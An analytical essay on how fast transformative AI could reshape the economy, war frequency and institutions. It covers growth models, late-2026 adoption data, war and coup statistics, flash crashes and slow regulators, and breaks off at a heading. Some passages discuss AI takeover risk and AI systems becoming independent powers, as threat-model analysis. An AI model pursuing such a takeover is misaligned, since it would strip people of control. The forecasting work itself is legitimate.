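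Erdil thinks people overestimate these delays. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, he argues that the usual examples of overregulation are housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, none of which would have doubled the economy. Even if he is right that most barriers to AI would fall eventually, they might not fall within four years, since housing rules have survived for decades despite their cost.

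Leaving a bottleneck out of a growth model can also make its forecast too low. Trammell explains in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that the missing obstacle might already have been slowing the economy. If AI removed it, growth could be faster than the model predicts.

GDP misses some of what AI does because it barely distinguishes a large improvement in some goods from a far larger one. Suppose half of what people buy, measured by spending, becomes ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same price. The same money then buys 1.8 times as much of a fixed basket of goods. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper, the money would still buy only about twice as much, because the unchanged half would take up nearly all the spending.

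AI that a lab uses for its own research also barely shows up in GDP until the lab sells something as a result. Christiano thinks the transition would look more gradual if accountants counted the future value of AI progress as it happened, and Kokotajlo accepts that the share prices of AI companies would be a better guide than GDP. But GDP includes spending on data centres as companies build them, so output can rise because people expect AI to be useful, before it has replaced much labour.

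### Growth without an intelligence explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth but doubt that AI research inside a few labs would start it. Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He expects AI to transform the economy in the same way, with many industries improving together and supplying one another.

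In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett call this a "general automation explosion". US labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. Additional capital, such as machines and buildings, accounts for about half. US employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so AI that can do ordinary jobs has a far larger market than AI that can only do research.

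They also think researchers would be among the last workers AI could fully replace. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI able to do all this could already do most other jobs, so the public would see repeated waves of automation well before growth became explosive.

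This is persuasive about medicine but much less so about AI research, which happens mostly on computers. The figures on economic value don't settle which would be automated first either, because a lab can use AI for its own research without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator, even if automating ordinary office work would eventually be worth more. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects AI to automate much of AI research before the wider economy. He gives even odds that AI would then take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to all of it.

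Erdil and Barnett argue that faster researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. In US manufacturing, labour and capital substitute for each other with an elasticity of about 0.7. They calculate that if the same elasticity applied to researchers and experiments, a software explosion would stall before making AI ten times more efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

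Their expected dates are also much later than those of most people who fear a sudden takeover. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he doesn't expect US growth above 5% until about 2055 to 2060. His views may have changed between these forecasts, but together they imply at least a decade in which AI could do any remote job while the US economy grew at fairly ordinary rates. Kokotajlo's point of no return could easily fall within that decade.

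### Capability and growth in late 2026

AI's ability to do paid work has risen much faster than its effect on the economy. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

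A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Neither figure shows how much of a company's work AI does, and a business that uses it for a few emails may count the same as one that has automated a department.

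The need to check AI's work could explain part of the gap. Suppose checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, and a person redoes every project that AI gets wrong. At a 2.5% success rate, using AI takes more human time than not using it. At 41.3% it saves 31% of the time, and at 90% it saves 80%. If this is roughly right, AI became worth using for such projects only during the past year, and most of the savings are still to come. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, so it shows little about nursing or construction.

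World output hasn't accelerated, and the IMF expects it to grow slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. US growth did rise, from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter to 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, credits AI investment and consumer spending.

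However, one good quarter is weak evidence. The first estimate for the same quarter was 3.4%, and quarterly rates since the start of 2025 have ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Electricity and computers transformed American life while growth stayed close to 2% a year for more than a century, according to a participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Besiroglu replies there that AI, unlike those technologies, could substitute for human labour in general. Present growth figures can't test that claim because businesses still use AI unevenly.

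Christiano's first premise looks strong, since weaker AI systems have been useful and each generation has been more useful than the last. His prediction about output looks weaker, because AI is improving so quickly that the economy may not have four years to respond. Yudkowsky predicted normal growth, but so did Erdil, and so would anyone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees has held up less well, because an AI can complete two-fifths of freelance projects to a professional standard even though it fails most of them.

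Kokotajlo's argument requires the gap between capability and adoption, though the gap doesn't show that AI could soon take power. The evidence is mixed for Erdil and Besiroglu's view. AI has already sped up research at Anthropic while most US businesses don't use it at all, roughly the reverse of the order they expected. But in October, Epoch AI judged that AI still couldn't automate AI research, and extra computing power may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. Besiroglu told Patel that \$100 billion in revenue for OpenAI wouldn't change his mind much, but \$500 billion would.

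Much of this disagreement is about dates. When Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high", because there wouldn't have been time to build much more computing power. The doubling test also depends on dates. If world output first doubled within a single year in 2029, it would meet the test only if it had grown 37% a year in both 2027 and 2028. If that first doubling came in 2035, growth could stay normal until the end of 2030.

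## Would wars and revolutions come more often?

Unlike Kokotajlo's point of no return, which would come only once, wars and revolutions recur. A decade of very fast AI could contain centuries' worth of them if their frequency depends on how much thinking takes place, but would contain about as many as any other decade if it depends on calendar time.

### Fifty years or several thousand?

The 2024 argument between Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, which also covered how fast AIs would think, began when Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within the next 50 years at perhaps 10%. He thought it might be significantly higher in the very long run. Greenblatt replied that 50 years was a strange unit, because the period might resemble several thousand years of history. He assumed that AI would take off within about 30 years and that nobody would coordinate to slow it down much.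 On that schedule, events in the last 20 years would have to move roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as they do now for the whole period to contain several thousand years of history.

Barnett agreed that the point was roughly right. But he recalled that someone had checked a dataset of wars and found little sign that they became more frequent as economies grew, so he thought calendar time might be the better measure. Greenblatt replied that economic growth had never made anyone think ten times as fast, so the historical data didn't cover the case he had in mind.

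The total amount of thinking per year seemed more important to Barnett than the speed of each mind, and that total had already risen a great deal as the population grew. Greenblatt expected AIs to reach good judgments on major questions much sooner than people do. Since further reasoning would add less and less, he thought they would also make the decisions much sooner. Barnett replied that a growing population had also raised the number of good decisions per year.

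Greenblatt thought the large strategic decisions that lead to wars were different, because more people have to agree on them and meetings take about as long as they always have. He guessed that the rate of these decisions might have changed by about a factor of three in either direction, which would be too small to notice among the other influences on war. The thousandfold rise he expected in the speed of thought would be much easier to notice.

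He also compared fast AI to speeding up time. If we redefined a year as ten trips round the Sun, there would be ten times as many wars per year, and he thought fast AI would have much the same effect. This is true by definition if everything speeds up equally, but it doesn't show how much more often wars would come if thinking sped up a thousandfold and other things sped up much less.

Finally, Barnett asked why AI might resemble a speeding-up of time. The reason could be that AIs think faster, that the economy grows faster, or that the world makes more good decisions per year. He thought the first reason was confused, since fast thinkers who rarely make decisions would rarely start wars. The other two changes had already happened without making war much more frequent.

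Greenblatt and Barnett both qualified their claims, which narrowed the gap between them. Greenblatt allowed that other changes might cancel the effect of speed, and that more intelligent parties might have reasons to fight less. Barnett called his own historical evidence highly tentative. They still disagreed about whether large strategic decisions would speed up along with the minds that make them.

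### Upheavals on digital timescales

Greenblatt pointed to two earlier works. In one, Bostrom and Shulman consider wars, revolutions and expropriations (seizures of property) that keep happening at their historical intervals, but with those intervals measured "on digital rather than biological timescales". A human would then have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman describe what would follow if upheavals came this often, but don't argue that they would. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace and lasting protection for people's livelihoods.

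If society runs at 1,000 times human speed, an 80-year human life spans 80,000 subjective years. With one upheaval per subjective century, that life would include about 800 upheavals. A person with a 99% chance of keeping their savings through each one would have about a 0.03% chance of keeping them through all 800. For the person to have even odds of living 80 years without an upheaval, upheavals could come no more than once every 115,000 subjective years on average, which is more than ten times as long as any human institution has lasted.

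In *The Age of Em*, Hanson finds it hard to promise that em civilisation, and with it the protection of human property, would stay stable over tens of thousands of subjective years. Retired ems that run slowly depend on the same stability as humans do, and in his account its absence limits how long they can expect to live. If upheavals came once per subjective century, his two-year em era would contain about 20 of them.

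However, even if subjective time is the right measure, the historical interval between wars and revolutions might not apply to ems. Hanson thinks poverty would make ems more inclined to war than people are now, while their greater subjective age would make them less so. Their large cities suggest fewer small wars and more big ones. Ems needn't fear death, but they would still fear the destruction of war. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, partly because a ruler could think faster than everyone else. Such rulers might make revolts rarer.

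Bostrom and Shulman add a reason to expect more attacks, which is that conquering digital minds would be more profitable than conquering humans. An army that massacres a human population destroys most of what the country produces, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware intact can take over the production. Some of these arguments suggest more frequent upheavals and others suggest less frequent ones. Nobody has a good way to combine them, so "one upheaval per subjective century" is an assumption for illustration.

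### From calendar time to subjective time

Suppose upheavals strike at random, on average once per 100 years of whichever kind of time matters. The chance of at least one in a period of length $T$ is

$$1 - e^{-T/100}$$

If calendar time matters, the chance over the next 50 years is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. Suppose instead that subjective time matters, and that society runs at ordinary speed for 30 years and at ten times that speed for the other 20. The 50 calendar years then contain 30 + 200 = 230 subjective years, and the chance is 90%.

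The truth could easily lie between these two cases. We can model this by making the rate of upheavals proportional to $s^{\theta}$, where $s$ is the speed of thought and $\theta$ measures how strongly upheavals depend on it. If $\theta$ is 0, faster thinking doesn't change how often upheavals happen. If it is 1, thinking 100 times as fast makes them 100 times as frequent, and if it is 0.5, ten times as frequent. The table gives the chance of at least one upheaval in the 50 years, with the last 20 at the higher speed.

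| How upheavals depend on speed | 10 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($\theta = 0$) | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Weakly ($\theta = 0.25$) | 48% | 61% | 76% |
| Moderately ($\theta = 0.5$) | 61% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Fully ($\theta = 1$) | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A weak link hardly changes the forecast at ten times human speed, but it nearly doubles the probability at 1,000 times. At that higher speed, $\theta$ would have to be below about 0.1 to keep the probability under 50%. So if Greenblatt is right about the speed, his argument doesn't require upheavals to speed up as much as thought does. Barnett can accept a modest link if AIs settle within 10 to 100 times human speed, as he expects, but at much higher speeds his argument holds only if there is almost no link.

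### Did war keep pace with the economy?

History can at least show whether war has followed output or population. For full-scale wars between states, the record mostly supports Barnett.

The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who compiled statistics on war in the first half of the twentieth century. He proposed that wars begin at random at a constant rate, like the upheavals in the calculation above. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the timing of wars between 1823 and 2003 is statistically indistinguishable from Richardson's model. The standard dataset contains 95 wars for those years, roughly one every two years.

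World output grew nearly sixtyfold over about the same period, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, and population grew sixfold. If wars had become more frequent in proportion to output, or even to population, we would see it. With 95 wars, we could miss a rise of about 50% between the first half of the period and the second because of chance variation, but we could hardly miss a doubling. Greenblatt's claim that wars are so few that the evidence must be tiny is therefore too strong.

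His other, better objection is that the same two centuries brought nuclear weapons, far more trade and many more democracies, any of which may have prevented wars that growth would otherwise have caused. A constant rate could therefore result from large effects that cancel out. Such neat cancellation over 180 years would be a coincidence, but the data can't rule it out.

Clauset also examines how deadly wars are, which matters to anyone who expects more of them. Richardson proposed that the number of battle deaths $x$ follows a power law:

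$$\Pr(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset estimates $\alpha$ at 1.53, so wars above any given size are only about three times as common as wars above ten times that size. Very large wars are therefore rare but not extraordinary, and they become more likely as the number of wars rises. If ten times as many wars took place in a century, the deadliest would typically kill about 77 times as many people. The Second World War killed roughly 17 million in battle, and 77 times that is about 1.3 billion, so the formula must break down before that point. Still, more frequent wars would probably make the deadliest one worse.

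### More countries, more disputes

The answer changes if we count smaller conflicts. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2012) reports that conflicts between pairs of states have become steadily more frequent for 130 years. The University of Warwick gives the averages as 6 a year between 1870 and 1913, 17 in the period of the two world wars, 31 during the Cold War and 36 in the 1990s. These figures count pairs of countries, so a war with many participants counts many times. Harrison and Wolf count 155 opposing pairs in the Second World War alone.

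Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, reject the claim and find that wars between states have become rarer. They define a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths, while Harrison and Wolf include any open display of force, such as mobilising an army or violating a border. Of the 1,553 disputes in which a state used force short of war, only about a fifth have recorded deaths, and some of the disputes consist of a coastguard seizing a foreign fishing boat.

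Harrison and Wolf concede that they should have written "conflict" or "dispute" instead of "war". Only 107 of their 2,229 events, less than 5%, count as wars in the dataset. But they show that the rest aren't all trivial. More than half of the disputes with force short of war involved action by both sides, and the category includes Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia, for which the dataset records no casualties. The upward trend also remains when they drop both displays of force and all years before 1914.

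The two sides disagree mostly about what to count. Harrison and Wolf accept that the number of wars per year has been flat or falling since 1816. They attribute the rise in smaller conflicts to the growing number of countries, from 47 in 1870 to about 187 in the 1990s. That growth raised the number of possible pairs of countries sixteenfold, from 1,081 to 17,391. Conflicts rose sixfold, so the average pair became about 60% less likely to clash in a given year.

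That average is a little misleading, because many of the new pairs are countries like Chad and Fiji, which are far apart and have nothing to fight over. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller therefore counts only pairs that could plausibly fight, such as neighbours and pairs that include a major power. He finds no long decline in how often these pairs used force. The rate tended to rise until the end of the Cold War and then fell sharply.

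World output also rose about sixteenfold between Harrison and Wolf's first period and the 1990s. If growth had caused the entire rise in disputes, $\theta$ would be about 0.65, with output in place of speed. For full-scale wars it would be about zero. The figure for disputes probably reflects the break-up of empires far more than growth, though it would be alarming if it applied to fast minds.

So there is a possible cause that Barnett's list leaves out: more parties able to fight. Harrison and Wolf calculate what happens when one more country joins a world of 187. A pair containing at least one non-democracy had about a 0.3% chance of a dispute in any year of the 1990s. If the newcomer isn't a democracy, it forms 187 such pairs, and the chance that it gets into at least one dispute is

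$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{187} \approx 43\%$$

in its first year and 99.6% within a decade. For a new democracy the figures are 24% and 94%. Most of these disputes would stay small, and the calculation treats them as independent, which they aren't.

AI could increase or decrease the number of parties able to fight. It might let small groups field a serious force without recruiting soldiers, or AI systems might come to act as independent powers. But if one country gained a decisive lead, almost no one else might be able to resist it. Neither outcome follows directly from how fast AIs think.

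In a separate discussion, Barnett describes wars as breakdowns of the institutions that normally keep the peace. He argues that even powerful parties usually gain more from law and trade than from fighting, and he expects future conflicts to have humans and AIs on both sides. If he is right, how often wars happen will depend on whether institutions can absorb new parties as quickly as AI creates them.

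### Recent wars, coups and uprisings

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts conflicts that involve at least one state and kill 25 or more people in battle in a year. It recorded 61 in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946 and about twice as many as in 2010. Most took place inside a single country. Neither world economic growth nor human thinking sped up between 2010 and 2024. The number of conflicts can therefore double within 15 years for reasons that neither kind of model includes, which makes a small effect of AI hard to detect.

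Revolutions are harder to count, and different kinds have followed different trends. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, lists 457 attempted coups, which peaked in the 1960s and were far less common by the 2000s. Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) finds that more mass nonviolent uprisings began in the 2010s than in any other decade since 1900, although a smaller share succeeded.

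Faster communication probably helps uprisings, which need crowds who can find one another, more than coups, which need a few officers who can act in secret. This is a reason to doubt that the frequency of all upheavals depends on the speed of any single process. If AI sped everything up, some kinds of upheaval might become much more frequent while others disappeared.

### When power shifts quickly

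Barnett's historical test has a gap even for economic growth. World output has never grown by much more than 5% a year for long, so the record can't show what happens when it grows by 100%. The difference could matter because of a mechanism that the political scientist James Fearon describes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength against a declining one, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

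A faster shift can make this motive stronger. If one country's economy grows by 10% a year and its rival's by 3%, the first takes about ten and a half years to double its size relative to the second. That gives diplomats time to negotiate and the rival time to find allies or copy what works. If the leader's economy doubles every year while the rival's still grows by 3%, the same relative shift takes just over a year.

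Weapons technology might change even faster. Harrison and Wolf point out that as weapons become more destructive, striking first can become more valuable and threats of retaliation less believable. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to speed up innovation in general, including innovations that make the means of global destruction available to many people.

A rapid shift could also make war less frequent by ending the contest before the weaker side decides what to do. The transition years might still include several dangerous moments. Fearon's mechanism depends on how quickly relative power changes, so faster economic growth could cause wars even if every mind involved ran at human speed.

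### A partial test in the stock market

Stock markets are one of the few places where important participants became much faster, as computers took over from human traders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that the New York Stock Exchange took 10.1 seconds on average to carry out a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. The number of trades per day in stocks listed on the exchange rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million over about the same period.

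The best-known result is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how an investment fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion, with no limit on price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

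At its lowest, the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, most of it within minutes. Then an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Share prices regained most of their losses within about half an hour.

Much smaller crashes were common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched five years of US share prices for sudden jumps and falls. To count, a price had to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction and change by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Human traders could hardly have caused these events, since most were over before a person could have understood and reacted to them.

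Both speed and trading rules contributed to the crashes. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, trace about two-thirds of the small crashes they study to a type of order, allowed under US rules, that lets a trader keep trading on one exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere. With different rules, the same fast computers might have caused far fewer crashes.

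Large crashes, however, didn't become more frequent. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by at least 20% from a peak nine times between 1957 and 2009, or about once every six years. Between 2010 and 2024 it did so twice, in 2020 and 2022. Two events are too few to establish a decline, but if the frequency of large crashes had increased as much as the speed of trading, there would have been dozens. The Dow's worst day on record, a fall of 22.6%, came in October 1987, when trading was much slower than it is today.

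Some crises have become shorter. In September 2008, depositors took 10 days to withdraw \$16.7 billion from Washington Mutual, an American bank that then failed. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew \$42 billion in a single day. They could spread rumours on their phones and move their money within minutes, though they thought no faster than the depositors of 2008. Bank runs of this size are still rare, but the time available to stop one has shrunk from days to hours.

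Markets therefore offer some support for both views. Greenblatt's fits the tiny crashes, which take place entirely among fast machines and became common once the machines arrived, while Barnett's fits the large ones, which come from recessions, pandemics and bad loans. But people still ran the funds, central banks and governments, so Greenblatt could say that the large decisions hadn't sped up yet. We can't tell from markets what would happen if AIs made those decisions too.

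By analogy, fast AI might first cause many brief military clashes between automated systems, in computer networks or along contested borders, without immediately changing the number of wars. The danger would then depend on how often these clashes escalate. If each of 1,000 clashes had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would be about 63%.

None of the 18,520 tiny market crashes led to a lasting crisis, which is reassuring. If each had even a one-in-6,000 chance of doing so, we would expect about three such crises. But an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once and later cancel trades made at absurd prices, as happened to more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash. Two rival armies have no common authority that could pause both for five seconds, and the damage from a missile strike can't be undone.

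## Which human processes would keep their own pace?

After computers took over stock trading, trades took a fraction of a second, but central bankers still met every few weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a similar mismatch across society. They think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade (a progress multiplier of 10), while people keep thinking and arguing at their current speed.

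### A century in a decade

Their argument starts from the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these two trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate. Epoch AI's more recent estimate that prices are falling 13-fold a year suggests that the first trend has continued.

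Once AIs did as much research as humans, total research effort would grow 13-fold in the following year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years. A rough calculation gives about 500-fold. Human effort growing at 4% a year would rise about 50-fold over a century, and fitting the same progress into a tenth of the time would take about ten times as much effort at each stage.

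Even in their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the projected increase still easily exceeds it. But that allowance is a guess, and some waits can't be shortened at all. They reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply most of the century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. That may be true, but patients would still have to wait for new drugs.

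"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" shows what such a decade would be like by retelling the years after 1925 at ten times the speed. In this version, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929 and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

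If everything sped up equally, the Kennedys would also think ten times as fast, and history would turn out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second comparison, in which technology advanced between 1925 and 2025 just as it did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had the same number of calendar years to deal with nuclear weapons, but only a tenth of the waking hours.

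Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested a more extreme exercise, imagining 500 years of history happening in five subjective years. Someone who starts in 1525 lives through a century every year. They see the first aeroplane in October of the fourth year and the Moon landing the following June. The Second World War lasts about three weeks.

This conveys the speed well, but not the unevenness. The traveller's neighbours live at the normal rate, so the traveller sees each of them born, grow old and die within ten months, and sees a four-year presidential term pass in 15 days. Every new generation grows up with the inventions of its time. In a real transition at that pace, the same people would have to adapt to all the changes, and one president's term would contain 400 years of them. The traveller also only watches, while the people making decisions have the full 500 years to make them.

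### What sets the pace

The table shows how much would happen during some processes of fixed length. The 15-day notice is the minimum that the FDA, the US drug regulator, must give before a meeting of one of its advisory committees. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may be one reason the meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

| Process | Length | Technological progress at ten times the earlier pace | Subjective time for an AI at 50 times human speed | Growth in output if it doubles yearly |
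|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an FDA meeting | 15 days | 5 months | 2 years | 3% |
| Pregnancy | 9 months | 7.5 years | 38 years | 68% |
| US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years | 200 years | 16-fold |
| Primary school | 6 years | 60 years | 300 years | 64-fold |

**Biology** is the hardest to speed up. In a model of faster minds, an AI could spend a subjective year studying a cancer patient's scans in about a week, but the tumour would still grow at its usual rate. In a model of faster growth, hospitals could afford to run many more trials at once, but a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years would still take five years, unless doctors accepted an earlier sign, such as lower blood pressure, as evidence. Better medicine might eventually slow ageing, but proving that it had would take a long time.

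People would notice how quickly their experience went out of date. A child would still need six years to learn what primary school teaches, but in that time the world would change as much as it did between 1965 and 2025. Parents and teachers would not know which skills to teach.

**Law and custom** set the pace of elections, trials and treaties, and people can change both, though usually slowly. Faster minds could write a legal brief in a minute or work through every possible clause of a treaty overnight, but they wouldn't bring the next election forward or make a jury listen faster. Faster growth would give courts and ministries more money, but also more new products and disputes to deal with. In either case, voters would choose a government on the issues of the day, and within a year or two it would face issues that nobody had mentioned in the campaign.

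People would also notice longer queues. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month, which is as many as it can process. If AI makes applications so easy to write that 3,000 arrive each month, someone who applies a year later faces a wait of two years. Speeding up one side of a procedure can therefore slow the whole procedure, at least until the office uses AI too.

How soon a treaty takes effect depends more on whether governments want it than on how fast it is drafted. The Paris climate agreement took effect within 11 months of its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still hasn't, 30 years after countries began signing it, because several states whose ratification it requires have refused. I doubt that faster drafting would have changed their decisions.

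The two models differ most on **physical building**. If only minds speed up, there would be many more excellent designs but hardly any more construction than before. In a model of faster growth, robots and factories multiply, so there would be far more building sites. A single house might still take months, partly because concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Output could still double if builders put up twice as many houses at once, at least until the economy had to double in less time than it takes to build a factory.

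**Pure information work**, such as programming, translation and financial analysis, has no such minimum time. A model of faster minds predicts that this work speeds up first and most, while a model of faster growth predicts mainly that it becomes cheap and plentiful. If it did speed up, office workers would notice that they had become the slow part of the process. OpenAI's Ultrafast service produces 750 tokens a second, so it can write 50,000 tokens in just over a minute. A person needs about two and a half hours to read that much.

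Most things people care about combine several of these processes. A new drug needs chemistry that computers can partly simulate, a factory, a trial in human bodies and a regulator's approval. Faster minds alone would speed up little besides the chemistry.

### A European deadline

In July 2026, for example, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks grant loans. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The duties for the first group had been due in August 2026, so they were delayed by 16 months.

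In the 16 months before December 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. That is one generation if only whole numbers count, but OpenAI released at least six new versions in that time, including GPT-6 Astra in early September (Agenda Pública, 2026). Version numbers are a marketing choice, so METR's time horizons are a better guide. If they keep doubling every 131 days, the best systems will handle tasks about 13 times as long in December 2027 as when the duties were first due, and nearly 50 times as long by August 2028.

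The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply weren't ready. The delay became law about eight months later, which is quick for the EU. Slow drafting doesn't explain the delay. An AI could write such a standard in an afternoon, but the companies, experts and governments involved would still have to agree to it. Faster economic growth wouldn't have helped much either, since the committees weren't short of money.

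### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider delays like this normal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading their use through the economy as organisations and laws adjust. Different factors limit how fast each stage can go, so inventing methods faster does little to speed up their spread through the economy.

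*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI's effects on society will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". US air traffic controllers, for example, still rely on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a regulation or something else outside the technology. In law and science, rivals may use AI mainly to outdo one another, with little benefit to anyone else.

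They warn against counting everyone who has access to a tool as a user. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. More recent figures show a similar but smaller gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, used it daily.

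The 1% figure can also support the other side. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Low use was partly due to a badly designed menu, not just slow human habits, and OpenAI fixed that problem with one release. Some barriers in companies may disappear as easily, especially if new firms organise themselves around AI from the start and have nothing to restructure, but those in air traffic control probably won't.

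Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on reform in their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they criticise people who point to a bottleneck without looking for ways to ease it. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. So a process that is slow today isn't necessarily slow by nature, and people can work on the speed of institutions in advance.

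Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions hold back the effects of AI, which gives people time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow, but fear that new technologies will arrive anyway and that institutions will have a tenth of the time to respond.

Which view is right seems to depend on whether a technology needs anyone's permission. A drug can't reach patients until a regulator approves it and doctors prescribe it, so a slow regulator delays it. But a new weapon, or a way of breaking into computers, needs only the few people who want to use it. Slow institutions might therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers. The normal-technology view works best for activities that need broad cooperation, which include most of the economy.

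### Faster advice

Institutions might also speed up by using AI themselves. Greenblatt's argument about wars relied on AIs reaching good judgments much sooner than people do, and a government advised by such AIs might need less time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build AI tools for advice and negotiation now, and to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use them. But they expect the speed of human brains and official schedules to keep limiting good decisions. They also note that some choices can't wait for better advisers. For example, rivals might agree to share power only while none of them knows who will win.

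Amdahl's law applies to government decisions as well as laboratory research. Suppose a government takes 30 days to make a decision, spending 20 on gathering and analysing information and 10 on discussion between ministers. If AI does the first part instantly, the decision takes 10 days, which is three times as fast. But if events move ten times as fast, the government has only three days to decide. Ministers would then have to cut their discussions by more than two-thirds, make fewer decisions, or let AI make some of them.

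Some of this pressure already exists. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a series of urgent AI problems, a new one each month, that will increasingly overlap. He expects officials to make much of AI policy amid these problems. By "silent consensus" he means the AI industry's belief that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He told an audience at Harvard that people share this belief because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

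### Handing over decisions

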